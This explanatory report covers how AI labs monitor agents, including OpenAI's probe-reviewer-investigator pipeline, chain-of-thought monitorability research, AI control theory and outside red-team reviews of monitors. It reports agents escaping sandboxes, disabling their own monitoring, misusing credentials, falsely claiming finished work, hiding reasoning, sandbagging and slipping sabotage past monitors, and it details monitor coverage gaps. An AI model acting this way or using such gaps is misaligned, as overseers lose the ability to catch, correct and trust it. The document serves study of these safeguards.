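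| Stage | Turns checked | Cost per turn | Real cases passed on | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | 95 | 50,000 |
| Reviewer | 97,600, including the random sample | $0.10 | 86 | 975 |
| Investigator | 1,060 | $5 | 81 | 20 |

If the probes alerted people directly, staff would have to check more than 500 false alarms for every real case. With all three stages, they receive about 100 alerts, four-fifths of them real, at a total cost of about $16,000 a day. Without the probes, the reviewer would have to read all million turns, which would catch about four more real cases but raise the daily cost to about $150,000.

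The random sample is too small to catch many of the cases that the probes miss. In the example, it would catch about one every four days. It is mainly useful for estimating how many cases the probes miss, since each one found in a 5% sample suggests about 20 in the whole.

OpenAI skips the probes for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and sends these straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Because a turn can last a long time, the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

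### Coverage and alerts

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every other workload in which the model can use tools. It also covers internal Codex traffic and most workloads for the other models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools and in most other settings, including most external ones.

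Not all monitored activity gets an immediate human response. In August, OpenAI announced round-the-clock alerts for the most severe cases. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In October, according to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training could wake somebody at night. Other alerts waited for working hours, and OpenAI had turned them off for internal Codex traffic because there were too many false alarms to keep them on everywhere. Even the 20 false alarms a day in the example would soon wear out a night shift. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

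OpenAI monitors customers' use of its models differently from its own. It monitors some outside use of its most capable models but does not routinely send flagged cases to its staff. Where the software allows, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what happened, and companies can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Privacy commitments limit how much context some of these monitors can use.

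### A replay and a real alarm

OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the system would catch a repeat of the incident. The replay is a weaker test of how the monitors would handle something new, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. It also cannot show that people would have acted on the alert, and in June they had let a flagged run continue.

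An incident in September provides better evidence on whether the monitors can catch a real escape as it happens and whether OpenAI will stop valuable work in response. During a live training run, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

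OpenAI's October account does not publish detection rates, and one success is not enough to estimate them. OpenAI tested the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those running on Terra or Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, outside testers Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several weaknesses in the version that was running until 21 July.

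Monitors also depend on the software around them. In October, OpenAI found that its agents had switched off monitoring during ordinary coding work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

OpenAI uses other methods to look for what its monitors miss. *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes auditor agents that repeatedly change a model's tasks and surroundings in search of bad behaviour. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. OpenAI can then use the same scenarios to check whether its safeguards would have detected this behaviour.

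### Teams, pauses and computing power

This work is difficult to follow through OpenAI's organisation chart. The company had dissolved its Mission Alignment team by February 2026, less than two years after it closed the Superalignment team. A report about its Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from new models, is disputed. Monitoring also no longer belongs to one research team, since the alerts go to security and training staff as well as alignment researchers.

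In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra might cross the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Sam Altman gave another reason when he told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by thezvi.

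Altman has also said that OpenAI moved computing power to alignment and monitoring. In its August account, the company similarly reported a significant increase in computing power for chain-of-thought monitoring and said it had reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment. It gave no amounts, so outsiders can't check the scale of the change. A figure would be useful after the dispute over the 20% promised to the Superalignment team. The pauses are stronger evidence, because they delayed OpenAI's own research at a time of intense competition.

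OpenAI has also become more open about failures. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The company still decides what its monitors look for and which cases to disclose.

### What happens to the training signal

When a monitor flags an example during training, OpenAI keeps the example in the run and doesn't change its reward. This follows from its 2025 finding that models penalised for revealing misconduct may learn to conceal it. It also allows training to continue during an investigation.

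Because flags stay out of the reward, an agent that cheats and earns full marks is still trained to cheat, even if a monitor flags it. A flag helps only if it leads to another change, such as a repaired task, a better grader or a halt to training. OpenAI tracks the number of flags over the course of each run and uses it in deciding whether to continue, modify or stop the training. The flags therefore still affect which models are kept, which leaves room for the slower selection effect that Korbak and colleagues describe.

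OpenAI still works on the rewards themselves. Its plan after the July incident includes graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. Such a grader could mark down the database agent for finding a colleague's password, even if its finished program is perfect. An agent can now earn a reward for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also using reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour across more of its reinforcement learning, training models to be honest about their actions, and building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

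The new graders supervise training, but they address an easier problem than the weak-to-strong experiments did, because they mainly target failures that OpenAI has already seen and can describe. OpenAI's plan gives no figures for the graders' accuracy. The graders could also conflict with the monitoring policy if they score the chain of thought as well as actions and results.

OpenAI has also published research on faults that nobody thought to test for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to detect and identify such faults from users' responses to an answer. A user who complains that a program has lost records, for example, supplies information that no grader had during training. The method is less useful for errors that users don't notice, which are the ones that most need scalable oversight.

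## Shared work on reading models' reasoning

OpenAI's monitors work best when a model writes down what it is about to do, and so do those of its competitors. If one company gained an advantage by building models that no longer reason in readable text, the others would be under pressure to follow, and all of them would lose the same safeguard. Rival groups therefore had a reason to work on the problem together. The position paper in which Korbak and colleagues set out a shared agenda in July 2025 has 41 authors:

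| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Apollo Research | 2 |
| Redwood Research | 2 |
| METR | 1 |
| Other companies, non-profits and universities | 8 |

The two lead authors worked at the UK institute and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All 41 authors signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

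Some of those employers have since taken up the subject formally. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its partnership with the UK institute to include techniques for monitoring reasoning. All three companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls such monitoring a valuable layer of defence that works best against harms requiring complex reasoning.

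### Why hard tasks need written steps

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. While a model computes its next token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then takes it as input.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can carry out one step, and a task takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model must go through its layers at least ten times, and between passes only the written text can carry its latest results forward. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn from human text to use words much as people do. This second point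 depends on models continuing to use words that way, and a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings.

The argument is useful for safety only if the most harmful actions need hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do. For example, a model would have to plan ahead to copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed. But an agent with broad permissions might need very little reasoning to do serious damage. On easier tasks, a monitor relies on the model's tendency to write down more reasoning than it has to, and a model with something to hide might lose that tendency.

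Google DeepMind's alignment team did much to promote this argument. Shah and Farquhar recall that when the team began its experiments, many researchers thought the chain of thought was useless because it often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The team replied that these misrepresentations occur mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the written steps. It also developed a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. In the example above, it is 100.

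According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's safety report, the company's latest model can often defeat a chain-of-thought monitor when it has a reason to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

### How the reasoning could stop being readable

Models' reasoning can become harder to read when training rewards or penalises it, even indirectly, and as reinforcement learning grows in scale. People wrote or judged nearly all the data that shaped earlier models, which kept the models' language close to ordinary human language. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and in some older experiments models trained on outcomes drifted away from ordinary English.

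A new architecture could remove the need for written steps. Researchers have built models that pass information through the same layers several times before writing anything. If the 100-layer model ran through its layers five times, it could do 500 steps without writing, and the 1,000-step task would require one written handover instead of nine.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and to publish the results, with their methods and limitations, in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. They also asked companies to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a company might go back to an earlier version.

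They did not ask for a promise to preserve readable reasoning at any cost, since a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. They also did not recommend for or against showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but their complaints might push a company to train the reasoning to look harmless.

### What models leave out

Anthropic had already shown how much a chain of thought can omit. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would include that influence.

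The researchers used six kinds of hint. Some were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others were more concerning, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

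In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time, even though the researchers had not penalised it for doing so.

These results show that a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is weak evidence that a model is behaving well. They do less to weaken the argument about hard tasks, because a model that copies a hinted answer no longer has to work through the question. Four of the study's authors later signed the joint paper, which recommends monitoring because it can catch some misbehaviour, but warns against treating the absence of warning signs as proof of safety.

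### Three kinds of test

The joint paper's request for better tests led to OpenAI's most detailed work on the subject. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability* to ask whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning to predict a particular behaviour, rather than whether the reasoning faithfully records the computation. They later explained in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that a model doing long multiplication may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor can still follow the incomplete record if it can supply that fact. A complete record can also be useless to a monitor, for example if it is in French and the monitor cannot read French.

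Their 13 evaluations are of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change one thing in the prompt, see whether the model's behaviour shifts, and ask the monitor whether the change was responsible. In one, the model has to diagnose a patient, and the added information is the patient's own opinion.
- **Process tests** use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. Experts list the theorems each solution needs. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find evidence of one of those solutions.
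- **Outcome-property tests** use situations in which the result itself reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the program passes its tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

The score for a monitor is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor with 99% on both scores about 0.98. A monitor that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

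The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, which matters when researchers compare models. Suppose a monitor that is right 99% of the time reads 10,000 records from each of two models. If half of the first model's records contain cheating, about 99% of the monitor's alarms are correct. If only 100 of the second model's records do, the monitor catches 99 of them but also raises 99 false alarms, so half its alarms are wrong. A measure based on the share of correct alarms would make the second model look much harder to monitor, although the monitor is equally accurate on both.

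Intervention tests need to adjust for behaviour that would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 85% of the time with the hint and 25% of the time without it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in at least that share of them gets a sensitivity score of 1. A monitor that reports it in 60% scores 0.60/0.706, or 0.85. Guan and colleagues multiply this score by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint.

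The first version of this method also sometimes penalised the monitor for failing to detect an influence that never existed, because a hint with no effect can seem to have one by chance. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues began using one part of the model's answers to decide whether a hint had worked and the other part to score the monitor. The correction showed that an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run had been a statistical artefact.

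OpenAI released most of the tests at the same time so that other developers could use them. One outside team did so in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash. The two models were equally easy to monitor on the process tests and on one test involving encoded hints.

### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

OpenAI's December 2025 results were mostly encouraging. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and a monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the actions and answers. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about long reasoning that left out hints, because OpenAI mainly compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, while Anthropic compared individual responses.

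Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex run. Two runs are too few to rule out that training at a larger scale would reduce monitorability.

Model size had a larger effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. At the same level of ability, a small model that reasoned at length was usually easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore choose the small model, though it would need more computation to run and perform slightly worse. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a monitorability tax.

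Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could monitor the more capable o3-mini. Later work extended this finding by showing that more time to reason helped a weak monitor more when it could read the chain of thought than when it could see only the actions. Monitors also improved when researchers asked the monitored model a follow-up question, such as whether it had relied on a hint, and the model's new reasoning revealed more than its reply.

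OpenAI used only its own models as monitors in these tests, which may have made its models look easier to read than other companies' models. In one environment, the tools a model needed were broken, and it could falsely claim to have finished the job. The researchers found real cases there in which the model's reasoning gave no sign of the lie. Such a lie takes almost no planning, so the argument about hard tasks does not apply to it.

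### Can a model control what it writes?

A monitor could also fail because a model deliberately keeps signs of misbehavior out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, a March 2026 study co-authored by Korbak, tested whether models can do this. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords, or ending every sentence with a given word. The score was the share of responses in which the reasoning complied.

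All 13 models scored poorly, from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had slightly more control. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced control, and one small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised scores slightly.

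OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring for now. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra. According to Forkast, Astra's controllability score was 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported from the system card that, in one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

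OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers encouraged Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The company found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But in OpenAI's tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

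Other companies' models have not changed as sharply. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind found no more control in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for reasoning length.

Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Press reports said that it uses a looped architecture of the kind the joint paper named as a threat, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, OpenAI, whose researchers were among the paper's signatories, has released such a model.

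### Penalising what a model writes

In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, models penalised for writing about cheating in their reasoning learned to hide it. OpenAI then advised other developers not to put strong training pressure on models' reasoning. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Anthropic has said it follows the same policy.

The results of such a penalty could be misleading. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 90 of those cases. After training with the penalty, it takes the shortcut on 80 tasks and mentions it in 30. A developer who counted only the mentions would see a fall of two-thirds, but shortcuts have fallen by only one-fifth, and unmentioned ones have risen from 10 to 50. To notice this, the developer needs another way to recognise shortcuts, such as the impossible coding tasks in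 OpenAI's tests. Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident, and one purpose of those tests is to detect the resulting damage.

A penalty probably does more harm the more often training triggers it. Guan and colleagues trained two models to obscure their reasoning. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chain of thought shrank drastically, and some of what remained was single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised the other for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking, and monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations. The researchers suspect that those topics seldom came up in training. A company could therefore damage its model's reasoning in one narrow area and not notice if its tests don't cover that area.

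This work does not settle whether developers should ever train a model's reasoning. Shah and Farquhar say that Google DeepMind has developed a framework for working out when a company can do so without seriously threatening the reasoning's readability.

### Why OpenAI's chief scientist relies on it less

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the joint paper and co-wrote "Monitoring Monitorability". In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, he called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether alignment training has worked, but wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

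The first concerns how people use the models. An agent's reasoning is now mixed with its tool use and its messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so they can no longer clearly separate out the reasoning they want to leave unsupervised. The tests described so far were not designed to measure this effect, so it is the hardest of the three to assess from outside.

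Pachocki's second reason is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, as Astra's controllability score suggests. The third is that better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning. The UK institute's measurements of Astra support this, as does OpenAI's earlier finding that larger models are harder to monitor at a given level of ability. The December 2025 conclusion that reinforcement learning had done little harm to monitorability may still be correct, because this loss comes from pretraining.

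Pachocki doesn't think the decline is inevitable. He hopes a better understanding of how training objectives interact will make reasoning easier to monitor again. He also wants to combine the chain of thought with monitors that read a model's internal activity. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress. Google DeepMind is also preparing in case reasoning can no longer be monitored. Shah and Farquhar expect their company would then turn to AI control, and its interpretability researchers are studying models that reason without text.

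### What the companies disclose

The joint paper asked developers to publish their test results. Davies and Bearman audited how far Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so by mid-October 2026. Their audit updates one that Davies and Oliver Guest presented in July at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and takes account of Astra.

The audit treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions. A model must need its chain of thought, the text must be readable, it must reflect the real reasoning, a monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something to watching the actions. Davies and Guest rated 21 possible disclosures for qualities such as how informative they are and whether outsiders could verify them, then chose the most suitable for each condition. All three companies received the same marks:

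| Disclosure | What the companies do | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture | Allow or offer some access, on their own terms | Partial |
| Readability | Google DeepMind uses the recommended type of score; the other two use their own measures | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests; Google DeepMind covers the subject in separate research | Partial |
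| Share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | All three report results, without a shared benchmark | Partial |
| Benefit of reading the reasoning as well as the actions | All three compare monitors with and without access to it | Full |

Davies and Bearman argue that full reporting is feasible because at least one company has reported something on every item. But no company earned full marks on the first four items, so for those the evidence shows only that partial reporting is feasible. The marks also depend on the judgement of a few people and hide differences between companies. For example, Anthropic gets full marks on the last item for comparisons in one sabotage evaluation, although the audit typically gives only a partial mark for results from a single domain or method.

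The companies now report much more than when the joint paper appeared. OpenAI was the first to report how much reading the reasoning helps monitoring as part of a routine model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. But because each company chooses its own tasks, monitors and definitions, nobody can use the published figures to tell whose models are easiest to monitor.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will also help companies coordinate, since each may be reluctant to give up performance for readable reasoning unless it can see its competitors doing the same. The first case, Astra, is discouraging because OpenAI reported the decline openly and drew heavy criticism, including from a US senator, but still released the model. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure may not be enough. They want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification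 organisation, to repeat the audit, because outsiders cannot reproduce a company's scores without its models' raw reasoning.

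## Control research and outside checks: Redwood Research, METR and the UK institute

If developers can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning for warnings, they will depend more on AI control. Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI system as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is severely misaligned.

In the case of the agent that moves customer records to a new database, an oversight researcher wants to grade its program correctly, so that training teaches it to keep every record. A control researcher allows for the possibility that this training failed and asks what the agent could destroy if it tried, given its permissions and the checks around it.

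### Two failures before a catastrophe

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt set out the case for this approach in May 2024, in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They were concerned with scheming, in which a model deliberately acts to improve its chances of eventually seizing power and conceals this from its developers. For a scheming model to cause a catastrophe, training must have produced a schemer and the safeguards must then fail to stop it. The risk is

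P(scheming) × P(safeguards fail, given scheming)

If the first probability is 20% and the second is 10%, the risk is 2%. The second probability is conditional on the model scheming, so the calculation doesn't require the two failures to be independent.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt treat the model as an insider who may be dishonest, much as Google DeepMind's later plan does. They argue that with current methods, it is much easier to estimate the probability that a scheming model could cause harm than the probability that a model is scheming. Good behaviour cannot show that a model isn't scheming, because a schemer would also behave well when watched. But researchers can test what a model is able to do. In a control evaluation, a team plays the scheming model and looks for ways to cause harm despite the safeguards. If the team is at least as good at this as the model would be, its failure suggests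 that the model would fail too. The team has more time and can try again after a mistake, whereas a model that gives itself away may not get another chance. Shlegeris and Greenblatt count catching the model trying to cause harm as a success, since the developer would then know that the model had a serious problem.

If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, they would expect the real figure to be more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation might be flawed. One of their reasons for confidence has also weakened since 2024. They expected testers to have an advantage because models could do little planning without writing it down, but the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that models are becoming more able to do so.

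Control still needs some scalable oversight, because somebody has to judge whether an action is subtly dangerous. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect control researchers to borrow oversight methods and adapt them for models that may collude. But a reliable judge is not enough, because if careful judging is slow and expensive, a developer can apply it to only some actions and may miss the harmful ones. Developers also have alternatives to better judgement, such as keeping their most capable models away from work that nobody can check.

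### Why a small non-profit went first

Redwood Research is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In its first control paper, from 2023, it tested safeguards in a simple programming setting. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote their essay a few months later, they knew of no other research that had demonstrated a control evaluation.

According to Redwood, researchers who worried about scheming had mostly worked on alignment or had not distinguished it from control. Many had rejected arguments for control, and the people who made those arguments usually ignored the main difficulties, such as models colluding with one another or trying to evade detection. Redwood thought control could succeed despite these difficulties, at least for the first AI systems able to do a great deal of useful work.

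The subject probably also suited a small organisation. Control evaluations required no research breakthrough and could begin with existing models. Shlegeris and Greenblatt wanted the evaluations not to rely on a model's internal activity. Redwood could therefore develop the method without training a frontier model, but only the companies could apply it to their most capable systems.

### From Berkeley to London and the labs

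By April 2025, UK AISI was publishing its own research on control. Control appealed to its researchers because it might reduce the risk from misaligned models without a fundamental breakthrough, and they saw control evaluations as evidence for a safety case. In May, techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) described a control team within the institute's work on technical solutions.

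The institute has kept this team separate from its Alignment Team. According to UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, control methods don't reliably scale past a certain level of capability because the work becomes too difficult for human auditors, so more capable systems would need alignment as well. In *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)*, Stastny, Korbak and colleagues (2025) set out control problems for outside applicants to the institute's fund. Shlegeris was a co-author.

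In 2026 the institute added a Control Red Team, which grew out of its earlier research on control evaluations and safety cases. UK AISI's job advertisement, *Control Red Team*, lists two tasks for the team. It will work out how to measure whether a safeguard would prevent harm, including harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and it will test the monitors that frontier companies use.

The companies had begun to adopt the idea by then. FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026) describes control in early 2025 as mostly scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at the UK institute and Anthropic. A year later, FAR.AI and Redwood held a conference on the subject for 200 people. At that point OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents, and Anthropic had added a mode to Claude Code in which a model decides whether to permit each action. Anthropic and Meta were reporting tests of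 whether their models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Google DeepMind published its roadmap for internal agents in June.

Companies' monitors have mostly caught confused or overeager agents, and FAR.AI reports that work on such misbehaviour may not fully apply to scheming models. The conference's opening talk raised the possibility that safety techniques are already available and that the main constraint is companies' willingness to give up some capability to use them.

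### Is control worth the effort?

John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) makes the main objection to control research. Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligent systems, which control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to contain. In his view, earlier systems matter chiefly because developers will ask them how to align their successors. He expects the answers to be "slop", meaning research that looks convincing but is wrong, and nobody can safely test a solution to this problem. Developers could therefore wrongly believe they had solved alignment, even if the model they relied on was perfectly controlled and not scheming.

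Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully. Suppose it is 10%, and that later systems bring a 50% chance of catastrophe if the world gets that far. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfect control of the early systems would raise that to 50%, while halving the later risk would raise it to 67.5%.

Alignment offers the larger gain on these invented numbers, but control could still be the better use of the next researcher's time if progress on it is much easier. The two risks are connected, because a scheming early model could sabotage the research meant to make later models safe.

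Shlegeris gave a version of this reply. He agreed that Wentworth had described control's main limitations reasonably well, but did not think they justified devoting less than about 20% of safety research to it. He saw a clear benefit in preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research, and he considered getting useful research out of a scheming model part of the purpose of control. Another commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* argued that control would give people more time to work on alignment by keeping conditions more stable.

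Other commenters doubted that control would gain any time. They argued that companies could use controlled models to speed up the development of superintelligence as much as they sped up alignment research, so alignment research might never catch up without a pause. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to most alignment plans that do not include a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. One commenter worried that preventing small disasters would also prevent the alarm that might lead people to avoid a large one.

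About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, Shlegeris expects the opposite, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

Wentworth's argument supports oversight research more strongly than it supports abandoning control. Slop is work with flaws that its judges miss, and scalable oversight is meant to solve that problem. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can do serious damage without any long-term plan to seize power. Monitoring and containment can limit such damage, so control is useful even if early scheming turns out to be rare, though this benefit is more modest than preventing a catastrophe.

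### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

A company that runs its own monitors usually decides how to test them and what to publish about the results. METR has done much of the outside review. It began as an evaluation project at the Alignment Research Center and became an independent non-profit in late 2023.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the monitoring of its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring, and estimated that only 75–94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety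 group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

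### Reviews at other companies

Anthropic had hosted a similar exercise a few months earlier. *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes the three weeks METR researcher David Rein spent testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version.

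METR published more of the findings in May. Rein concluded that Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but would be much less likely to catch any particular attack. This judgement is more useful to outsiders than a count of weaknesses because it concerns how well the whole system works.

The UK institute has tested an internal monitor at Google DeepMind and several versions of one at Anthropic, and found weaknesses in all of them. Its work influenced how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how to turn such findings into an estimate of overall safety. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot test of the permission mode in Claude Code.

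Other reviews covered more than monitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents working inside four companies. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack, under terms that Greenblatt describes. Their three researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. The access and publication rules differ widely:

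| Review | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Internal systems, information and staff | Short summary, then fuller findings in May |
| METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information | Companies could redact their own information but could not veto the report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
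| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 agent transcripts and conversations with staff | Public report on the agents' behaviour only |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

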